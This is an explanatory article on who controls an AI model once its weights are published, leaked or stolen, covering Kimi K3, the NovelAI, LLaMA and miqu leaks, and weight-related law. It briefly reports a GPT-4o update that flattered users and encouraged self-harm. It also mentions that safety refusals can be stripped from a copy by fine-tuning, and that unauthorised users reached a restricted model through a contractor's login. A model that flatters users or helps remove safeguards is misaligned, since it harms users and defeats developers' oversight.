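# Open and leaked AI model weights: who controls a model once others hold a copy

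## What are model weights, and what does a company control while it keeps them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learned in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns a user's text into numbers, then repeatedly multiplies them by the weights and adds the results. Training starts with weights that are close to random and adjusts them, over trillions of words of text, until the model's output becomes useful. The developer then saves the weights to files. Anyone with those files and suitable software and machines can run and change the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

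Developers differ in whether they release their models' weights. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, keeps Claude's weights private and lets people use the model through an app or an online interface. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, posts the weights of its Kimi models for anyone to download. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps GPT-5's weights private but published those of two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Weights can also get out against a company's will. In either case, the company loses most of its control over what the new holders do with the model and has no dependable way to regain it.

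### What the files contain, and what they need

Moonshot's largest model, Kimi K3, is a convenient example because many people have documented what they did with it. The company announced K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, arranged in large tables and stored in 96 files that a person could not read as text.

The files also do nothing on their own. A program has to load the tables and apply them in the right order, which depends on the model's design. Many organisations use a free program called vLLM for this. K3's design is unusual, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how the program's developers had to redesign the component that stores finished work on earlier text for reuse. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the company contributed code to help them. Even so, one user reported on Hugging Face, the best-known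 website for sharing models, that they could not get K3 to work under vLLM on the machines they had and succeeded only with a rival program, SGLang.

Having the weights is slightly less useful than it sounds, because running them also requires code. For a published model, the developer and many volunteers usually supply that code. Someone who obtained the weights of a closed model with an unusual design would also have to obtain the code or reconstruct it.

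Most of the expense of a model is in training it, and copying the files costs almost nothing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. K3's files come to about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary two-terabyte disk and takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. The copy is also exact. Hyperstack, a company that rents out servers, put the files on four machines and verified them byte for byte. Rivals who obtain a manufacturer's blueprints still need a factory to make the product, but someone who copies a model's files already has most of the product and needs only the machines to run it.

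### From closed to open source

"Open" and "closed" are the two ends of a scale on which Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access. The last two levels share a row in the table because they differ only in whether the licence restricts use.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) | Closed |
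| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 | Closed |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Closed |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed |
| Weights for download | Run, study and alter the model on any suitable machine | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight |
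| Weights, data and code for download | All of that, and study or rebuild the training | BLOOM (BigScience) | Open-source |

The step from the fourth row to the fifth matters most for control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats the point at which weights become downloadable as a qualitative break in the developer's relationship to the model, which seems right. Before that point, a company can loosen its terms one month and tighten them the next. K3 reached it within a fortnight. Until 27 July, people could use the model only through Moonshot's own services, and after that they could run it on their own machines.

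People use the terms "open-weight" and "open-source" loosely. Many call Meta's Llama models open source, although Meta attaches restrictive licence terms and the only code it publishes is for running them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi as both open-weight and open-source, on the grounds that its source code is public. The stricter definition of open source also requires enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the model. Moonshot itself calls K3 "open-weight".

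Weights leave a developer's control when the developer publishes them, when someone it gave access to leaks them, or when an intruder or disloyal insider steals a copy. In a leak, for example, a researcher might receive a copy under agreed terms, and that copy then turns up on a public website.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, for a small fraction of what the original training cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes. Anyone with the weights can do this, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service for models whose weights they keep private. Distillation is training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). It transfers ability without copying any weights, so a company can lose its advantage over competitors even if its weights never leak.

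### What a host can do, and what survives

When someone uses a closed model, their request goes to machines that the company runs or rents, and the company decides what happens to it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a host can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. They conclude that the developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. This is correct but incomplete, because the developer loses some powers more completely than others, and pricing, which they leave out, is a special case.

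| Control | While the company hosts the only copies | Over a copy that someone else holds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The company can log requests and search them for abuse | Lost; it may not even know that the copy exists |
| Refuse requests | The model has learned to refuse some requests, and separate filters block others | Partly lost; learned refusals travel with the weights until the holder removes them, and filters run only if the holder wants them |
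| Ban accounts | The company can shut a user out | Lost; the holder needs no account |
| Patch | A fix reaches every user at once | Lost as a power; the company can offer a new version and the holder can ignore it |
| Set prices | The company sets the price of every request | Partly lost; it still prices its own service, but others can offer the same model |
| Withdraw the model | The company can switch it off or go back to an older version | Lost; it can close its own service, and the copies keep running |

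A company that keeps its model's weights can ban users. CBS News reported that Anthropic had found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because the requests passed through its own systems. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company would have seen the requests.

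Refusals can come from separate filters or from the model itself. Filters are programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. A developer can publish them along with the weights, but a user who controls the machine can leave them out. The refusals that the model learned in training are part of the weights, so a copy initially includes them. Removing them takes some further work, such as fine-tuning, which is cheap.

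A company that holds the only copies of a model's weights also sets the price of using it. Moonshot charges $3 for a million tokens of fresh input to K3 and $15 for a million tokens of output, a token being a word or a piece of one. Those were the only prices while Moonshot held the only copies. Now other companies can run K3 and charge what they like, subject to the licence, so Moonshot has to compete with them in selling access to its own model.

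Much of this control passes to whoever runs the copy. A cloud company that hosts K3 for its customers can log their requests, filter them and close accounts, just as Moonshot can on its own service. But if one host turns a user away, the user can go to another. Anyone with enough hardware can also run the model privately, where neither Moonshot nor a cloud host can monitor or block their use.

A company that hosts a model has imperfect control over it. Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, but the host has a chance to notice and respond.

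### Why publication is final, and a leak may become so

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version without users having to do anything. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If evaluators had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

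To undo a publication, a company would have to find every copy and get every holder to delete it, and it has no list of holders. If even one copy remained, the model could spread again, because a copy of a copy is as good as the original. Many copies will also have changed, since people fine-tune a published model, merge it with others, compress it and upload the result under a new name.

Takedowns make a model harder to find. Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code, can remove files, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers, who will not search for long. It does not stop a determined person who saved the files earlier or finds them on another site.

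A developer's only real control over publishing a model's weights is when to do it, if at all. It can first offer the model through its own interface, watch what people do with it, and publish the weights later or never. During the days when K3 was available only through Moonshot's services, the company could still have decided to keep the weights private.

A company has more control at first after a leak than after publishing the weights, because few people hold the files. It may know who they are, since it gave them access, and it can demand that they delete their copies. If they comply, the leak goes no further. Developers can also build a hidden pattern into the weights to help identify a leaked copy, though making such patterns survive later changes to the model is an unsolved problem. Once a single recipient posts the files where strangers can download them, the number of holders becomes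 unknown. The company then has about as little practical control as if it had published the weights, except that it never granted anyone a licence.

A company whose closed weights are stolen or leaked is in one respect worse off than a developer that publishes its weights. A developer that plans to publish can prepare, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data or testing how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues point out that weights stolen from a closed model might lack these precautions, and the same is true of leaked weights. A company that expected to rely on its filters and its ability to ban users may have done little to make the model safe without them.

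By contrast, a thief who wants an advantage over others has a strong reason to keep the files secret. Stolen weights may therefore stay with a single holder for years, possibly without the company finding out.

### Who can run 2.8 trillion numbers?

The size of a model's files is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes. K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Moonshot trained K3 to work with much less precise numbers and published it in a format that uses 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, which reduces the total to 1.4 terabytes.

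The actual files are about 11 per cent larger than that, at 1.56 terabytes. Part of the difference comes from the format, MXFP4, which adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 numbers. This brings the average to 4.25 bits per number and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest of the difference presumably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored at higher precision.

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights are in the memory of GPUs, the specialised chips that do the multiplying. That memory is expensive, and it is the obstacle rather than disk space. K3 reduces computation by using only some of its weights at a time. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, it contains 896 blocks of weights called experts and uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are in use at any moment. This does little to reduce the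 memory needed, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be loaded.

An H200, a data-centre GPU made by NVIDIA, has 141 gigabytes of memory. A standard server holds eight of them, or 1,128 gigabytes in all, which is too little for K3. (At 16 bits, K3 would fill five such servers and leave only 40 gigabytes free across forty GPUs, which is too little to work with, so a user would want at least six.) The user who reported on Hugging Face joined two H200 servers. The weights took up about 103 gigabytes on each of the sixteen GPUs, and the system needed 13 minutes to start. It then produced 16.8 tokens a second for one request. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 a second, or fewer than three for each request, which is slower than most people read. The user expected newer chips to do substantially better. The setup guide, vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026),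 gives a minimum of eight of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips and recommends several servers for real traffic. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips).

Kimi K2.6, an earlier model from the same company, has 1 trillion parameters. vLLM's guide, *Kimi K2.6*, lists eight H200s, or about 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a single server is enough. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* explains how to run the previous version on one such machine in a shared computing cluster. A much smaller model with 20 billion parameters, roughly the size of gpt-oss-20b, needs about 10 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a good laptop can hold.

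A laptop owner can run the smallest of these models at home. A university department or medium-sized firm can run K2.6 if it can pay for one very expensive server. Running K3 for more than a handful of people takes the hardware of a cloud company, a large corporation or a national computing centre, whether owned or rented. Everybody else will use K3 as they use a closed model, by sending requests to somebody else's machines, though they can now choose whose. A private person who can't run K3 can still keep all of it on a disk and pass it on years later to someone who can run it.

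## What happened when companies' weights leaked?

The best-documented leaks are those of an image model made by NovelAI (October 2022), Meta's language model LLaMA (March 2023) and a Mistral model that circulated as "miqu" (January 2024). These models were much smaller than K3, and many people could run them on computers they already owned. None of the companies got its weights back. There is no public evidence that any of them lost much money, although nobody outside the companies has the figures.

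### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service, run by the American company Anlatan, that generates stories and pictures with AI. On 3 October 2022 it launched an image generator that was especially good at anime. Anlatan had started from Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights Stability AI had published that August, and fine-tuned it on pictures from the anime site Danbooru. Three days after the launch, NovelAI suffered a data breach, and its source code and model files began to circulate.

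People usually call this a leak, but a breach suggests an intruder, which would make it a theft followed by public release. Nobody seems to have publicly established who took the files.

People could use the leaked files immediately. Analytics India Magazine reported that they passed the model around the internet and could make images that NovelAI had reserved for paying users. A developer known as AUTOMATIC1111, who maintained a free program for running Stable Diffusion at home, added a feature after the leak that let the program work with NovelAI's files. According to a diary on novelai.dev, a Chinese-language community guide, users had the program running on a laptop graphics chip with 4 gigabytes of memory by 10 October. A day later, a new version had a setting that brought its pictures closer to those of the paid service.

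NovelAI accused AUTOMATIC1111 of stealing its code, which he denied. Analytics India Magazine sides with him, arguing that his code was public before NovelAI's. The outcome of this dispute over code made no difference to the people who already had the weights.

According to the guide, download links were going dead by 19 October, and it asked readers with spare capacity to host new ones. Anlatan also seems to have complained to Google in November about sites distributing the leaked files. The complaint's text is available second-hand in the Hugging Face thread *anything-v3.0 DMCA*, where users argued over whether it was related to Anything V3, a popular anime model. The argument was hard to settle because hobbyists often merge models, blending the weights of two or more into one. Many people believe that a large share of the anime models of that period contain some of NovelAI's weights, but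 a merged file doesn't list the models it was made from.

NovelAI survived the leak. Within days of the breach, it published a technical post explaining how it had improved on Stable Diffusion, and by March 2023 Anlatan was among the first customers to rent NVIDIA's then-new H100 chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. NovelAI's guide *Image Generation Models* lists several later paid models, including one it trained from scratch. In August 2024, NovelAI itself published the old anime weights for research and personal use, nearly two years after strangers had started sharing them. The number of subscriptions it lost in between is unknown.

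### LLaMA, March 2023

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and decided on each application separately. Approved researchers received a complete copy, which was much riskier than letting them send requests to a model on Meta's machines.

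On Friday 3 March a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to the whole set of weights, and it spread quickly online, CyberScoop reported in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. BitTorrent has no central server to switch off, and a file becomes easier to get as more people download it.

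Futurism's *Loose Lips* infers that the leaker was probably someone to whom Meta had given early access. That inference is likely correct, since few others had the files. The copies may also have had more than one origin. In a transcript that shawwn (2023) posted, The Verge asked one developer whether he had taken his copy from 4chan, and he replied that he had downloaded it from Facebook.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the decision to share the model with researchers, as Vice reported in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The company also sent takedown requests. GitHub told one user that Meta considered his copy an infringement of its copyright, and the page went offline. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. These steps worked against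 websites whose owners Meta could contact, but the BitTorrent copy had no such owner.

Outsiders then made LLaMA much easier to use. The smallest version takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the largest takes up 130. About a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest version on a MacBook with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, or about 3.5 gigabytes in total. The program came without weights, so users had to find their own.

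A few days later, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They generated the examples with one of OpenAI's models and put the total cost at under $600. Alpaca followed instructions far better than the original model.

Alpaca could have existed without the leak, because Stanford was the sort of institution whose applications Meta was approving. The leak mattered more for people outside such institutions. Without it, a hobbyist who read about Alpaca or llama.cpp would have had to apply to Meta and wait.

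### What harm did the LLaMA leak do?

In June 2023 two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak. Their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2023), is the fullest official complaint about any of these cases. The senators reported that LLaMA, when asked, wrote a note from someone posing as a person's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused the same request. They also reported that LLaMA gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism.

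The two do differ, because Meta had released LLaMA as a raw model, without the further training that teaches a chatbot to refuse requests. Approved researchers received the same model, and the leak gave it to people Meta had not vetted.

In their letter, the senators say little about what those people did with it. They mention users who automated their conversations on the dating app Tinder, and they note that Stanford withdrew its public demo of Alpaca because it gave false and troubling answers. They describe fraud, spam and malware only as easy to imagine. The actual cases of serious abuse they cite involve other models, namely Stable Diffusion, whose weights were public, and ChatGPT, whose weights were not.

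Three months is a short time, and someone who runs a model at home to write fraudulent emails leaves no record with the developer, so LLaMA may have done damage despite the thin list of harms. But the list suggests that any damage was too small or too scattered for two motivated senators to find.

The senators' criticism of Meta's judgement is stronger. They argued that the company should have known LLaMA would spread because the release had so little protection. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered giving them access through an interface or a closed test environment instead. Meta had relied on a licence and an application form, neither of which stopped a single recipient from leaking the weights. The senators also acknowledged that open models help outside researchers find faults and keep a few companies from dominating AI.

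### Did the leak cause Llama 2?

On 18 July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. According to a popular account, Meta had meant to keep its models restricted, but the leak led it to adopt open release as a policy.

The timing fits, and there is a plausible mechanism. After March, LLaMA's licence still kept law-abiding companies from building products on the model, but anyone who ignored it could get a copy in an afternoon. Meta had also just seen outsiders improve its model for free.

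But Meta was already unusually willing to share. IEEE Spectrum quotes Joelle Pineau, one of the heads of Meta's AI research, inviting researchers to build on an earlier Meta language model, apparently OPT (released in 2022), and to "pull it apart" in search of flaws. The senators noted in their letter that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Two days after the letter's date, Zuckerberg told staff that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach", VentureBeat reported.

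None of this quite shows that Meta would have published Llama 2 without the leak. Sharing a model with researchers is a smaller step than letting businesses use it, and in March Meta was still sending takedown notices to keep the first model restricted to researchers. The leak may have changed Meta's mind between March and July, or at least sped up its decision. Competition may also have done so, since OpenAI launched GPT-4 eleven days after the 4chan post, and a company that was behind in selling AI had good reason to give it away. The leak probably made the decision easier, but the public evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. Records of Meta's internal discussions from those months would settle the question.

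### Miqu, January 2024

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" put a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face without saying who had made it, and someone posted the link on 4chan the same day. The model had 70 billion weights. Users noticed that it took input in the same format as the models of Mistral, a French AI company, and that it did remarkably well on tests. Some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". Quantising a model means storing its weights with less precision so that it fits on cheaper machines.

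They were right that Mistral had made the model. Within days its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. It was an old model that Mistral had built by further training Meta's Llama 2, so that the company could start working with a few customers quickly. Mensch added that the leaked copy carried a watermark, but did not say whether that was how Mistral had traced it.

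Mensch proposed an edit on the model's page, saying that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. In the reply thread, Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, most commenters were delighted, and some asked Mistral to release the full-precision weights as well. One angry commenter told those users that the model was stolen and that most companies would have sent a takedown notice and perhaps sued.

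Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it already published some of its models and miqu was out of date. But it still gave away something valuable, since miqu beat Mistral Medium, the strongest model the company was then selling, in some early tests, according to The Decoder.

Only a compressed copy was circulating, so users expanded it back into a 16-bit format. As someone in the thread pointed out, this could not restore the precision that Mistral had removed, but it gave people a file they could train further. They fine-tuned it into a model called Senku-70B, and enlarged and merged it to make bigger models. The page for one of these, Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, lists its full lineage and includes a joke that nobody should use the model because it contains leaked weights. Another user reported that miqu answered short requests in under a minute on a rented server that had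 no GPU and cost $30 a month.

In June 2026, more than two years after the leak, the commercial hosting service Featherless still listed the expanded version on its page *miqu 1 70b sf*. It also offered a descendant called Midnight Miqu, with a warning about the model's leaked origin. By then, there had long been little practical reason to want the files.

### Later leaks, mostly of other things

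Smaller weight leaks have continued. The makers of Illustrious, another anime image model, charged for early access, apparently in 2025, and buyers uploaded the model for everyone else. A commenter on Hugging Face thought this was bound to happen and cited miqu as the precedent.

Several better-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved no weights, even when they were reported as leaks or thefts of models. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, through a packaging error. The release contained about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files, according to CPO Magazine. Competitors could study how Anthropic had built the product and read about unlaunched features, but they could not run Claude, because the program sends requests to a model on somebody else's servers. A breach at Suno, which makes AI-generated music, also exposed source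 code. The company said most of it was out of date, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*.

OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers the Claude Code leak and Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies used networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities. The "theft" in the title is closer to distillation, since the companies were collecting the model's answers.

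In April 2026 a small group from a private Discord channel gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because it thought the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. The group used the login of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and information from an earlier data leak at another company, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They reportedly used the model only for harmless purposes. Fortune (2026) also called this a leak, but the reports describe people using the model and don't mention anyone copying its weights. The host can end this kind of unauthorised use by closing the account.

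The episode is still a warning about sharing weights. David Lindner, a security executive, estimated in a Fortune interview that thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access to Mythos. If Anthropic had sent those companies the weights, as Meta did with LLaMA, any of those people might have been able to make the model permanently public.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of early October 2026, no frontier developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights. Even if none has, that is weak evidence that the weights are safe. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. A developer that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The OECD's incident monitor gathers its cases from news reports, so it would miss a theft that never reached the press.

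The likely motives for theft also favour secrecy. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee describes how a state could strip out a model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons work, or use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Neither use requires the state to reveal the theft. Selling public access would expose the thief, because the developer could recognise its own model, for instance by training it in advance to react to a secret phrase. It would probably also lose money, since the developer has more computing power and lower costs.

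Of the motives Banerjee lists, only an ideological belief in openness would lead a thief to post the weights for everyone, and he considers that motive very unlikely. His essay is brief and informal, but its reasoning suggests that the public is least likely to hear about the most worrying thefts. The NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu leaks became famous because somebody put the weights on the open internet.

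### Why a frontier leak could go differently

In all three cases, outsiders had the model working within days, and takedowns made it harder to find but did not remove it. People already knew how to run Stable Diffusion and Llama 2, which NovelAI's model and miqu were versions of, and Meta had published code for running LLaMA. Someone who obtained a closed frontier model's weights might have to reconstruct the code first.

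Hardware would be a bigger obstacle. Hobbyists did much to spread and adapt the leaked models, but few of them could run a model like K3, which has 43 times as many weights as the largest LLaMA. LLaMA's hobbyist users are therefore a poor guide to who would benefit from a model that large.

The companies would probably behave differently too. Meta and Mistral both gave away other models, so they could treat a leak as merely an embarrassment. A company that makes its money selling access to one closed model would have far more to lose, and would be unlikely to ask for attribution.

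The limited harm recorded from these leaks is the least safe basis for predicting what future leaks would do. The clearest case of harm involved Stable Diffusion, which reportedly appeared on 4chan in August 2022, shortly before its planned publication. Users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, though they could have done the same with the official release a few days later. LLaMA and miqu were both weaker than GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use within days of the first leak and long before the second. Someone who stole a model like Mythos would have abilities that its developer had judged too dangerous to sell to the public.

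## What legal rights does a company keep after its weights get out?

If a company's weights are leaked or stolen, it has strong legal claims against the person who took them but much weaker claims against most people who later hold copies. If it publishes the weights itself, it keeps only the rights its licence reserves, and those may be hard to enforce. Much of this is uncertain because no developer appears to have taken a case over the ownership of weights to judgment.

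### Does anyone own the copyright?

Copyright would be the most useful right because it can be enforced against anyone who copies the files, including people who never dealt with the developer and don't know where the files came from. But US copyright requires a human author, and an automated process sets a model's weights after engineers choose the data, design and training method.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), computer scientist Henderson and law professor Lemley conclude that copyright probably does not protect model weights. They start from the US Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance on AI-generated text and pictures. The Office compared prompting a model to instructing a commissioned artist, and reasoned that the user is not the author because the machine decides how to carry out the request. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer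 who picks the training data has no more control over the individual weights than a user has over the output. The guidance covers only what models produce, and Henderson and Lemley are the ones extending it to weights.

Another argument against copyright in weights is that American copyright excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights are a procedure for turning input into output. This objection would still apply even if a court accepted the engineers as authors.

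Like model weights, compiled software consists of long strings of numbers that people can't read, yet American courts have treated copying it as infringement since the 1980s. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote by hand, whereas weights have no handwritten original. That is a good reply, but it leaves room to argue about how much human control authorship requires. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters makes someone the author of the weights. A judge faced with an exact copy of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars might well want to find that it does.

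A developer could instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. But it rarely owns that data, and the claim would be embarrassing because AI companies are defending themselves in court against authors who say that models contain copies of their work. The code that runs a model is easier to protect because people wrote it, but holders of the weights can usually run them with somebody else's code, as K3's users do with vLLM.

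Copyright in weights faces similar objections in the EU, but the EU also has a separate database right, which the United States lacks. It lasts 15 years and belongs to whoever made a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the database's contents. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* argues that weights could qualify. The main obstacle is that the EU's Court of Justice counts money spent on collecting existing material but not on creating new material, and training looks like creation. The article argues that training gathers and organises information already present in the data, which seems strained, though no court appears to have ruled on it. Only companies and people based in the EU can hold the right. If it did cover weights, Mistral might have used it against people who copied miqu, but Meta, an American company, could not have used it to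 protect LLaMA.

### Trade secrets last until the files spread

Trade-secret law fits closed weights much better than copyright does, because it doesn't require an author. US federal law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily find it out by legitimate means, as long as the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive sets a similar test.

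The owner has to prove all this. An American jury awarded Comet Technologies $40 million over files that three engineers had allegedly taken to a competitor. An appeals court cancelled the award in 2026 because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the competitor had to prove the secrets were easy to find out, according to National Law Review's *$40 Million Trade Secrets Award Vacated Due To Trial Court Error*. A developer of closed weights should find it easy to prove that its weights were hard to find out, since nobody can work out trillions of exact numbers by using a chatbot.

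A company could find it hard to show that it took reasonable measures to keep its weights secret. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) lists such measures as a condition a model's owner must meet before suing. A developer that sent copies to hundreds of outsiders would need evidence that it had vetted the recipients and made them promise confidentiality.

Publishing the weights permanently ends their status as a trade secret. If a thief keeps the files private, the weights remain secret and the developer keeps all its rights, though it can enforce them only if it discovers the theft. If a thief or leaker posts the files, that person remains liable for the damage, but the developer's claims against everyone else weaken as more people obtain the weights.

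A Californian case about DVDs suggests how quickly a trade secret can be lost once it is online. In 1999, DeCSS, a program that could decrypt DVDs, spread across the internet. The film industry's licensing body sued Andrew Bunner, who had reposted it, for disclosing a trade secret. In 2004 an appeals court refused to uphold an order against him because the information was by then so widely available. The court also accepted that a brief or obscure posting might not destroy a secret. On that reasoning, a developer that got its weights taken down within hours might still have a trade secret, but Meta probably would not have had one a week after people began sharing LLaMA over BitTorrent.

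### Whom does a licence bind?

The licences on open-weight models vary greatly in their conditions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything provided they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, which also requires people to mark the files they change and includes a patent licence. Meta's Llama licences forbid a list of harmful uses and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

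A developer that chooses MIT or Apache deliberately gives up most of its rights, so enforcement matters mainly for licences like Meta's. A copyright licence permits something that would otherwise be infringement. If weights have no copyright, nobody needs that permission, and the licence can only work as a contract between the developer and people who agreed to it.

Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from its official page. But Henderson and Lemley point out that users often re-upload open-weight models with the terms changed or missing. Someone who downloads one of those copies has not agreed to the original terms.

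Even a person who agreed to the company's terms may have a defence in the United States. Federal copyright law can override a contract that tries to create something like copyright where none exists, but courts disagree about when it does. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties survives, and many courts have followed it. In 2022 another appeals court took the opposite view, ruling that the lyrics site Genius could not use its terms of service to stop Google from copying transcriptions of songs whose copyright belonged to others. In 2024 a judge in California rejected a similar attempt by X, formerly Twitter, to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts.

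Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worst under this doctrine, because they restrict copying and competition directly. Bans on harmful use have a better chance, since they concern what someone does with the model, but the people who break them are likely to be the hardest to identify. By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce such terms, even though many people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that made such images, without needing to rely on a model licence.

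California's AI Transparency Act still relies on licences. It requires developers to make licensees preserve a hidden label in AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the label. It is doubtful that revocation has any effect on someone who already has the weights and may not need a licence to use them.

### What did Linwei Ding take?

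Criminal law doesn't depend on the developer's licence or on whether the developer can afford to sue, but prosecutors have to prove what the accused intended. In the United States, theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15, and applies when the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one.

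The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, turned on that difference. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described:

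- Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and its GPU systems
- the software that lets the chips communicate and coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer
- a network card called SmartNIC.

These were plans for the machines that train and run large models. The department does not list any model weights among them.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of each offence. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

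In August, less than seven months after that conviction, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft counts standing, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He had ruled earlier that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, so the espionage counts failed on the evidence of what Ding intended and when. Prosecutors had presented the uploads of 2022 and 2023 as the theft, but Ding did not apply to a Chinese government talent programme until late 2023. The judge also saw no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors might have done better by charging the December download as a separate theft. At a hearing, Chhabria doubted that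 they had presented that version to the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it too low for what Ding had done. The government has appealed over the espionage counts, and Ding has appealed over the theft counts.

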